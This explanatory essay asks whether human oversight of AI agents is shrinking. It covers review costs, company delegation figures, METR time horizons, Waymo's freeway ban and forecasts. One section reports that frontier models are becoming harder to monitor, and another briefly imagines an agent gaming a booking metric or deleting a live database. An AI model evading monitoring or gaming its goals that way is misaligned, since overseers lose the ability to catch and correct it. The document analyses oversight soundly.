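| Changes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Changes reviewed | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Errors that escape | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Cost of review | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |

If the volume doubles and the error rate halves, the same number of errors reach users as before. The cost of review doubles, so catching one error now costs $5,000 instead of $2,500. If an error that reaches users also costs $5,000, review just breaks even.

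The last column is closer to what happens when reviewers can't put in more hours. There, the tool is twice as accurate, but 75% more errors reach users. At the company that set out to double its output, pull requests tripled, so the error rate would have had to fall by about two thirds to keep the number of faulty changes level, even without accounting for the reduced human review.

This trade-off may be worthwhile. The team in the example has twice as much software, and each change is less likely to be faulty. Whether users are better off depends on what the extra changes do for them, and the flat usage of new apps suggests that some of the changes do very little.

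### What checking costs for text

The time people spend checking text is harder to measure, because offices don't record when somebody starts reading a report or sends it back. The existing figures cover only parts of the work, such as the 4.5 minutes that clinicians in simulations spent editing each draft note. The time savings that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues are their own estimates, and METR's developers thought they had saved time when they had actually taken longer. The scientists' estimates also come from the people who used the tools, not from the colleagues who read the output.

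Those colleagues may bear much of the extra work. Suppose the library's manager saves two hours by having a tool write a twelve-page report that should have been three pages. If nine council members each spend an extra fifteen minutes finding the point, they lose two and a quarter hours in total, but a survey of the manager would record only the two hours saved.

Asking the readers instead would also be difficult, because they often can't tell whether AI wrote a document, they remember the worst examples best, and they disagree about what counts as "poor". They also lost time to bad reports before these tools existed, so an estimate of the hours lost to poor AI documents means little without the same estimate for documents that people wrote. Timing readers as they work through both kinds, without telling them which is which, would give a better answer.

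The rule for when a check is worth its cost also applies to text, and is most useful when applied to one statement at a time. Suppose each statement in the report to the council has a 2% chance of being wrong, and checking one against the records costs $5 and catches 90% of errors. For a statement that could lead the council to waste $50,000 on an unnecessary room, the check prevents an average loss of $900. For a passing remark that would cost $50 in confusion and corrections if wrong, it prevents an average loss of 90 cents. The manager should check the evening bookings and the hours when groups were turned away. If she doesn't have time to check the passing remarks, she can delete them.

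## Is the need for human help shrinking?

AI agents are finishing a growing share of tasks without help, but most long tasks still fail or need a person to step in. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026, twice the share in March. On benchmarks, the length of task that the best models complete half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Long tasks still need checking despite both trends, because a success rate of 50%, or even 80%, leaves many failures that can't be found without a check.

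### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's November report groups the tasks its researchers delegate by how long a person would need to do them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the shares that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

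The share that failed or needed help fell from 77% to 54% for the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% for the longer ones.

In September, OpenAI published figures for January to July and explained how it judged success. It presumably used much the same method in November. An AI agent examined the sessions and classified their outcomes, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The human times are also estimates, so a task in the first group might take a researcher ninety minutes or a whole day.

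Leaving out unclear cases can change the success rate a good deal. Suppose 37 of 100 tasks succeed, 43 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate is 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%. If the share of unclear cases stays about the same from month to month, the trend in the reported rate is more reliable than the rate itself.

An intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing. A researcher may interrupt because she has changed her mind or a hint will save an hour. The figures also cover only the tasks people chose to give an agent.

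### Changes in what people delegate

An agent's success rate can rise without the agent improving if more of its tasks are ones it already does well. At the rates given earlier for OpenAI's agents, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code, the overall rate would be 36% if a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, and 57% if three fifths were monitoring. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this, because tasks of the same length can involve very different work.

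The mix of work at OpenAI changed during 2026 in ways that could push the rate up or down. In its September report, OpenAI noted a marked increase in agents' work on monitoring runs, which they do best, but it also found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which are harder. Outside OpenAI, the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to Johnston, Holtz and colleagues in *The Shift to Agentic AI*.

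The Rundown AI points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain OpenAI's rising success rate. Only a large change in the mix of delegated tasks would double the rate in seven months by itself, so at least part of the improvement probably comes from stronger models. Testing the March and October agents on the same tasks would show how much.

Some kinds of human help are becoming less necessary. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support.

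People may still be intervening more often in total, because they are running many more agents. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. If the number of tasks grew as fast as the median researcher's spending, the share of tasks needing help would have to fall by three quarters to keep the number of interventions level. That share fell by less than a third between March and October. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of tasks, though, since a long task costs more than a short one.

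### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, even though AI was already writing most of the company's production code. A single correction counts the same as rewriting half the change, so the 88% doesn't show how much help each change needed.

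Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so an outsider would want to check a sample. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, but still needed an engineer's approval to deploy it.

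The 46%, the 12% of code changes that needed no human help at Google DeepMind, and the 26% measure different things, so ranking the companies by them would be a mistake. A company could score well on one measure and badly on another.

Outsiders have had little chance to verify any of this. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the assessment covers the speed of progress rather than how often people have to help.

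### How METR's time horizon works

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), covers a longer period than the companies' internal figures and uses the same tasks for each model.

METR first recruits software engineers to attempt each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results. Longer tasks generally have lower success rates, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

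log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half. The agent's speed doesn't affect its horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

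The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

### How reliable the horizons are

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make the strongest statistical critique in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller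 achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The best models' 50% horizons passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this doesn't undermine them. It matters more for their 80% and 99% horizons, which can still fall in the flat region, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon from 25 minutes to 5.

Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR lacked usable measurements of human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

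The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between engineers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including engineers' failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers, a possible problem that remains untested. Their times would then make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

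Estimates of long horizons are also imprecise because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded from the result that her January forecast, which had the best horizon reaching about 24 hours by the end of the year, was much too low.

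### Work with slow or unclear feedback

Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on, so progress there may not carry over to work that takes judgement. The November update therefore added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that models do worse than experts where feedback is slow or unclear.

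Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both tasks are very different from fixing a booking page, but they resemble parts of human oversight. Designing a good test means working out what a result would prove, and scoring an argument means judging work that has no answer key. If models improve faster at writing code than at making such judgements, people will spend less of their time on repairs and more on specifying and reviewing. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report described something similar. They criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", although they also said that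 Codex had helped produce key ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why a 50% horizon doesn't justify unsupervised use

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week. If a user gives it 100 week-long tasks, it will get about 50 wrong, and she won't know which. To leave it unsupervised, she needs to know how short tasks must be for failures to be acceptably rare.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this in 2025. His constant-risk model assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

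*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

and the longest task it completes with probability *p* is

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have about a 1.7% chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of work. Its horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 95% | 3 hours |
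| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

The required rate depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example, a $60 review was worthwhile when more than 2% of changes contained a $5,000 error. Under the constant-risk model, this agent fails 2% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, so reviewing longer tasks would save money. If an error costs $500,000, the cutoff falls to about 40 seconds, and almost every task needs a review.

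Measured horizons suggest that the constant-risk model overestimates 80% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that give GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while constant risk would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The older o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 30 minutes under constant risk, but METR measured 20. If the agent with the 40-hour 50% horizon had the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be about 7 hours instead of the 13 that constant risk predicts.

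The predictions are too high, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. An agent fails some short tasks because it lacks information, such as the library's need for cleaning time between bookings. If 5% of tasks depend on something the agent can't find out, it can't reach a 99% success rate, however short the tasks are. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found is also inconsistent with a constant risk per minute. If the risk were constant, a capable agent would be about 15 times as likely to fail a 30-minute task as a 2-minute one. The model's predictions can also be too low, since an agent that tests its work can fix a mistake before it makes the task fail.

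Data from around the 50% mark can't easily show which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and a constant-risk curve to models' results on mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, but they diverge at high success rates. For the agent with the 40-hour horizon, METR's formula with GPT-5's slope gives a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes, compared with 35 minutes under constant risk.

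Nobody has tested either figure properly. An agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. The METR data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed contain only 228 tasks of all lengths. But both estimates are a tiny fraction of 40 hours, so a "40-hour horizon" does not mean that an agent is safe to leave alone for a week.

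METR's measure also counts all failures the same, whether the agent stops and says it can't finish the task or deletes the live database. The second kind of agent needs much closer supervision.

### Benchmarks and real work

Even the 50% figure may not apply to a user's own work. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a scorer, while real tasks depend on half-written notes and on what colleagues already know. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that their research organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context themselves, and the researchers judged the results by the same standards as human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the marks. This is high for work that nobody designed as a benchmark, but somebody would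 still have to find and supply what the models missed.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and real use is far larger. He uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to estimate how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time inside each company. Benchmarks would predict tasks 33 times as long for the same models at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the most capable models available on September 1, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

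The larger ratios are a poor measure of the gap between benchmarks and work, because they also reflect differences between models. The smaller ones avoid that problem, but other differences remain:

| | Benchmark horizon in Naam's comparison | OpenAI's internal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chosen partly because a program can score them | Whatever researchers delegate |
| Success | The result passes the scorer | An AI classifier judges that the agent succeeded without human intervention |
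| Human time | Mostly measured | Estimated |
| Model's result | Converted from a general index of benchmark scores | Observed in use |

Some of these differences make the gap look larger than it is. An agent that needs one hint fails OpenAI's standard, even if it saved its user most of a day. Naam did not have a METR measurement for every model, so he calculated time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Any error in that conversion affects the ratio.

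The choice of 80% matters even more. METR's formula can be fitted to OpenAI's two published rates for each month, treating each group of tasks as if they all took the middle length (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes). The results are rough, particularly for 80%, which lies well outside the range of the data:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
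| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. It also barely grew in seven months, which fits his claim that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the forecasts predict. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but not drastically so. A writer could therefore use the same data to claim rapid progress or hardly any, depending on which success rate they choose.

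The 80% horizon may be low partly because some tasks would fail whatever their length. Critics of Naam's essay have suggested that some delegated tasks may be impossible, and others may lack essential information. If this were true of 30% of OpenAI's tasks, the agents' success rates on the rest would be about 66% and 50%, and their 80% horizon on those tasks would be nearly 80 minutes instead of 16. Nobody knows the true share, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on it. Users would still have to deal with the impossible tasks, though a stronger model might recognise them sooner.

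At a 50% success rate, where OpenAI's data are more informative, the gap is smaller but remains. METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, more than five times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures. Even the low end of METR's confidence interval is more than twice OpenAI's figure. The comparison mixes two companies' models, but OpenAI's agents had seven more months of progress, which should have narrowed the gap. Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of the real tasks people can hand over, though the size of the gap is much less certain than his ratios make it look.

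## Will more capable models make oversight unnecessary?

More capable models will probably take over much of the reviewing and repair work that people do now, but somebody will still have to decide what a program or report is for. Oversight is likely to last longest where nobody has decided the requirements, or where one rare failure does more harm than all the ordinary ones combined. Informed forecasts of when AI will outperform people at everything differ by about a decade.

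### Capability has outrun the forecasts

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it to arrive by 2030, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

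Cotra's January forecast of time horizons was also much too low. Predictions about the limits of AI have done badly lately, which is a reason to doubt any claim that AI will never manage a particular kind of checking.

In the best reply, which Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Somebody had already stated the Millennium problem exactly, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a solution. Patel answers that the models solved it without the abilities Ord describes, so they may not need them to transform AI research, where laboratories mostly want measurably better results.

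That answer works better for AI research than for the library's report to the council, because working out what the council needs to know is a large part of the manager's job. Patel doesn't claim that models can already do such work. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls current models worse than people at almost everything and points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. The run of surprises is strong evidence that AI will keep improving quickly at well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence that it will do so at other tasks.

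### Human error as the standard

People make mistakes too, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from AI. By this reasoning, oversight should end once AI errs less often than a competent person. Coding agents weren't far from that point in 2025. Their merged changes needed repair about 1.6 times as often as people's, so cutting that rate by a little over a third would have made the two equal.

But teams also review competent people's work, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of it. An agent that is as reliable as a colleague should therefore be treated like one, which usually means that somebody reads its code. Teams would have reason to end review only if the remaining errors did too little harm to justify the effort of finding them.

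A model and a group of programmers can also have the same average error rate but fail in different patterns. Suppose 1,000 libraries each need a booking page, and each page has a 2% chance of a privacy flaw. If 1,000 programmers work independently, about 20 libraries will have a flaw, and the flaws will differ. If one model writes every page in the same way, there is a 98% chance that all the pages are safe and a 2% chance that they all share one flaw. The expected number of flawed pages is 20 in both cases, but an attacker who discovers the shared flaw can use it on every page. Real models fall between these extremes because they don't write identical code each time.

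Shared mistakes do have the advantage of being easier to fix than twenty different human mistakes, each of which has to be found separately. Once somebody finds a shared mistake, the model's developer can train against it and every library can run the same test.

### Checking by machine

*What's the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?* (Bennison, 2026) gives a developer's account of why human review may fade. Bennison still reads pull requests but adds less to them than he did a year or two ago. He says there is more code than he can read, agents get most of it right from the start, and AI reviewers are very good at flagging the agents' mistakes. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests on his own projects, which has changed how he spends his time.

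At the largest scale, people could not read every change. According to Anthropic figures cited by Bennison, the company merged more than 30,000 changes a day in September, up from fewer than 1,000 in January. At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a day's work for 625 people.

Bennison also raises the main objection, which is that if AI both writes and reviews the code, no person understands it, and the company will need AI to explain its own software from then on. This matters more for some projects than others. Osmani bases the amount of review partly on how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a prototype loses little by not reading the code, but a team that will maintain a program for ten years loses the knowledge its members used to pick up from one another's changes. A good model can reduce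 this loss by explaining code on request, but the team then has to judge whether the explanation is right.

AI reviewers also share blind spots and miss faults that depend on unwritten rules. More capable models will miss fewer kinds of faults. They won't learn an unwritten rule just by being more capable, though they may be quicker to detect that they lack one.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

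A team also has to check what an agent does while it works. The team can use software to monitor the agent's actions and block harmful ones. This monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's commands, written reasoning, or both.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor in this way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable. While testing new models before release, they tracked the properties that monitoring relies on. Many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

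So a new model may write better code than the old one and still need closer supervision of its actions. The finding is about how easily people could catch misbehaviour, and a model that is hard to monitor may still rarely misbehave. But a team that plans to replace human approval with an AI monitor can't assume the monitor will get more reliable as the agents improve.

Other safeguards don't depend on monitoring the agent's reasoning. An agent without a password for the live database can't delete the library's bookings, whatever its reasoning. Restrictions like this reduce what the agent can do for its user, so there will always be pressure to relax them.

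### The compiler comparison

Programmers once wrote instructions for the processor by hand. Compilers let them write in a more readable language, which the compiler translates into those instructions. When IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957, many programmers doubted that its output could match their own work. Today hardly anybody reads compiler output. Bennison suggests that AI continues this history by relieving programmers of deciding how to implement an object, as Python relieved them of deciding where in memory to store it.

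The comparison with compilers, the most appealing argument that people will stop reading AI-written code, leaves out a difference in what the two tools start from. The rules of the programming language give the library's overlap check, `end <= s or start >= e`, one meaning. If a compiler turns it into instructions that do something else, the compiler has a bug, and two engineers can agree on that without knowing anything about libraries.

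The request "Stop people double-booking rooms" leaves open whether one group may start as another finishes, whether an unconfirmed booking holds the room, and whether staff can override the rule. With two possible answers to each question, eight different programs would satisfy the request. If a model guesses each answer correctly 90% of the time, and the guesses are independent, it writes the intended program 73% of the time (0.9³), no matter how skilled it is at coding.

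| | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A program in a language with exact rules | A request in ordinary language and whatever the agent finds in the project |
| Same input twice | The same behaviour, as a rule | Possibly a different program |
| What makes the output wrong | It breaks the rules of the language | It differs from what somebody wanted |
| What people edit afterwards | The original program, which they compile again | Usually the code the agent wrote |

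The last row gives teams a reason to read an agent's code that they never had for reading a compiler's output. When programmers find a fault in a compiled program, they correct the source code and compile it again, replacing the old output. But a team usually keeps an agent's code and builds on it, without going back to the request that produced it.

Trust in compilers also took decades to build and still isn't complete. In 2011, University of Utah researchers reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. Developers of the most safety-critical aircraft software must still do extra checks on machine instructions they can't trace to the source code. Other programmers stopped checking compiler output because compiler bugs had become rare compared with their own.

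A defender of the comparison can reply that an agent could remove the ambiguity before it writes any code. It could ask the three questions about double bookings, write down the answers with tests for each, and get the manager's approval. Turning that document into a program is much more like compiling, and a strong enough model might do it so reliably that nobody needs to read the code.

This future is plausible for a lot of ordinary software. But the programmers who stopped reading machine instructions still read the programs they had written, and the library's manager would still read the document she approved. Bennison reaches a similar conclusion, that developers have to know what to build and why.

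### Somebody has to decide what is wanted

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling it, and that specifying tasks will be a large part of that work. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much manual labour and people moved into operating and monitoring the machines. They count audits and built-in limits as forms of control, along with a person approving each step. They also think companies will want control for commercial reasons, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

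Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's forecast, objects in Patel's follow-up that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures a model can't game. For example, if a library tells an agent to increase the number of room bookings, the agent might do so by abolishing the cleaning break.

The best reply is that models can help make these decisions. A model can prompt the manager about cleaning. It can also learn preferences from past choices and, given ten years of council minutes, may predict what the council wants better than a new manager could. Most questions in a specification are small, and the manager will be glad to leave them to the agent if it settles them sensibly.

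A model can correctly predict the library's choice, though, only if there is a choice to predict. Staff may want visitors to see who has booked each room, while a support group that meets there may want privacy. The model can set out the options and estimate how many people will object. The library could even let the model choose, but that would itself be the library's decision, which it could reverse. People may therefore spend far less time specifying what they want, but still have to do it.

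### Slow or unclear feedback

Models learn fastest from quick, clear results, and METR found that they still do worse than experts where feedback is slow or unclear. A test of the booking page takes a second, but the council may not know for years whether building another room was a good idea, and even then people will disagree.

Patel replies that gains made on clear problems carry over to vaguer ones. This argument is strong because such carry-over has already happened more than once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Developers refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other tasks. Patel also thinks researchers can measure general ability directly, for instance by timing how long a model takes to master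 a video game it has never seen.

But a model can become good at such work before anyone can tell that it has. As with code changes, showing that fewer than 2% of a tool's reports contain a serious error takes about 150 consecutive reports without one. If the council commissions four a year, that takes more than 37 years, and the council will have changed tools many times by then. It could use evidence from other councils that have the same tool, provided their reports are similar and somebody checked them properly. People may therefore keep checking work with slow feedback for years after they have stopped finding many problems.

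### Rare errors and larger tasks

Suppose that among 1,000 code changes, 40 have a nuisance fault that costs $500 and one leaks private records at a cost of $200,000. The total loss is $220,000. A better model makes a tenth as many nuisance faults but just as many leaks:

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance faults | 40 | 4 |
| Privacy leaks | 1 | 1 |
| All faults | 41 | 5 |
| Total loss | $220,000 | $202,000 |

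The number of faults falls by 88%, but the loss falls by only 8%. A team that tracked only the error rate would conclude that it could nearly stop reviewing. The example is more realistic than it looks, because the agents in Wu and colleagues' security tests almost never avoided flaws that exposed private information.

Better models may also reduce the leaks. An agent can write tests that imitate an attacker and try far more unusual cases than a human reviewer would think of. Human reviewers are also bad at spotting rare faults. Rare but serious errors therefore justify checks aimed at the code that could cause them, but they are a poor reason for a person to read every change to the opening hours.

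People also hand over larger tasks as the tools improve, which keeps the failure rate up. If an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks, then under the constant-risk model it completes about 71% of two-hour tasks. Suppose a new version completes half of all eight-hour tasks. A user who then moves from two-hour tasks to four-hour ones still sees a success rate of about 71%, although each success completes twice as much work.

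She could have kept to two-hour tasks and seen the success rate rise to 84%. Users who want less oversight can likewise use some of a model's improvement to get fewer failures on tasks of the same size. Those who move from two-hour to four-hour tasks also have half as many results to review for the same amount of work. They save review time only if a four-hour task takes less than twice as long to check as a two-hour task, which is more likely when the agent tests its work along the way and accurately reports what it tested.

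### What driverless cars show

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver in 15 American metropolitan areas, a rare case of people withdrawing supervision from an AI system on a large scale. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

The human figure is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at about 74%.

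Independent results also show Waymo's cars crashing less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes, so the size of the advantage there is much less certain than its existence.

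On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes what led to the order. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones, and its recall report in June listed more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

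California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways because of "recurring incursions" that earlier corrections hadn't stopped, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The company has since paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

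Waymo and the regulator can both be right because they looked at different things. Driving into a closure without hitting anybody doesn't raise the crash rate. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, the roads from which the state removed the cars, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about safety there. And an average over millions of ordinary miles would barely change even if the cars mishandled a rare situation nearly every time. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared weakness, since Waymo's cars run similar software.

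California's response is a useful model for teams that use coding agents. The state restored supervision only where the failures had occurred. Waymo's driverless rides continue on ordinary streets, and it can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get its freeway permission back, it must show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, and a lower overall crash rate won't be enough. A software team could let agents change the booking page's layout without review, require a person to review anything that touches private records, and add review where a particular kind of failure keeps recurring.

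The comparison has limits, and most of them make unsupervised coding look harder to justify than unsupervised driving:

- A passenger specifies a ride by giving an address, and everybody agrees that a crash is a failure. Each software request is different, and people may disagree about whether the result is right.
- People notice a crash at once, and American rules require companies like Waymo to report it. A privacy flaw can go unnoticed for years, and nobody keeps a comparable count of faults in software.
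- Road works don't go looking for the car that will misread them. Attackers search for the one flaw in a program, so its rarity offers little protection.

Human oversight is easier to keep for code than for driving, because code can wait a day for a reviewer. Nobody can review a car's decision to brake before it takes effect, so either a person or the car has to do the driving. But a team can also undo most bad code changes within minutes, so letting some mistakes through does less harm.

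### Which arguments bear on which part of oversight

| Part of oversight | Reasons to expect less of it | Reasons to expect it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Models can ask questions and learn preferences | Some requirements don't exist until somebody decides them |
| Steering | Models make fewer wrong turns and test their own work | People hand over larger tasks, and slow feedback gives the agent no sign that it has strayed |
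| Approving actions | Restricted access and automatic monitors can handle routine steps | A single irreversible action can cause a large loss, and models are getting harder to monitor |
| Reviewing | Machine checking improves, errors fall to human levels, and people may come to trust the code as they trust a compiler's output | Requests are ambiguous, some faults take years to show, and rare errors can dominate the loss |
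| Answering for the result | There are fewer failures to answer for | A model's skill doesn't determine who owes an explanation or compensation |

Steering will probably shrink the most. People steer agents mainly because they go wrong partway through a task, and OpenAI's agents already need less steering on tasks of a given length. Software seems likely to review most changes, while people concentrate on the dangerous or poorly specified ones.

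The future need for people to approve actions is the hardest to predict. Most approvals today are probably routine, and a person who clicks "yes" fifty times a day adds little protection. But if monitoring keeps getting harder, companies may need people to approve the few irreversible steps more carefully than they do now.

### How soon

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Such systems would then speed up AI research so much that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He estimates that a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

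Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback will be so strong. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly the same. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it can. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, but even he expects AI to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027.

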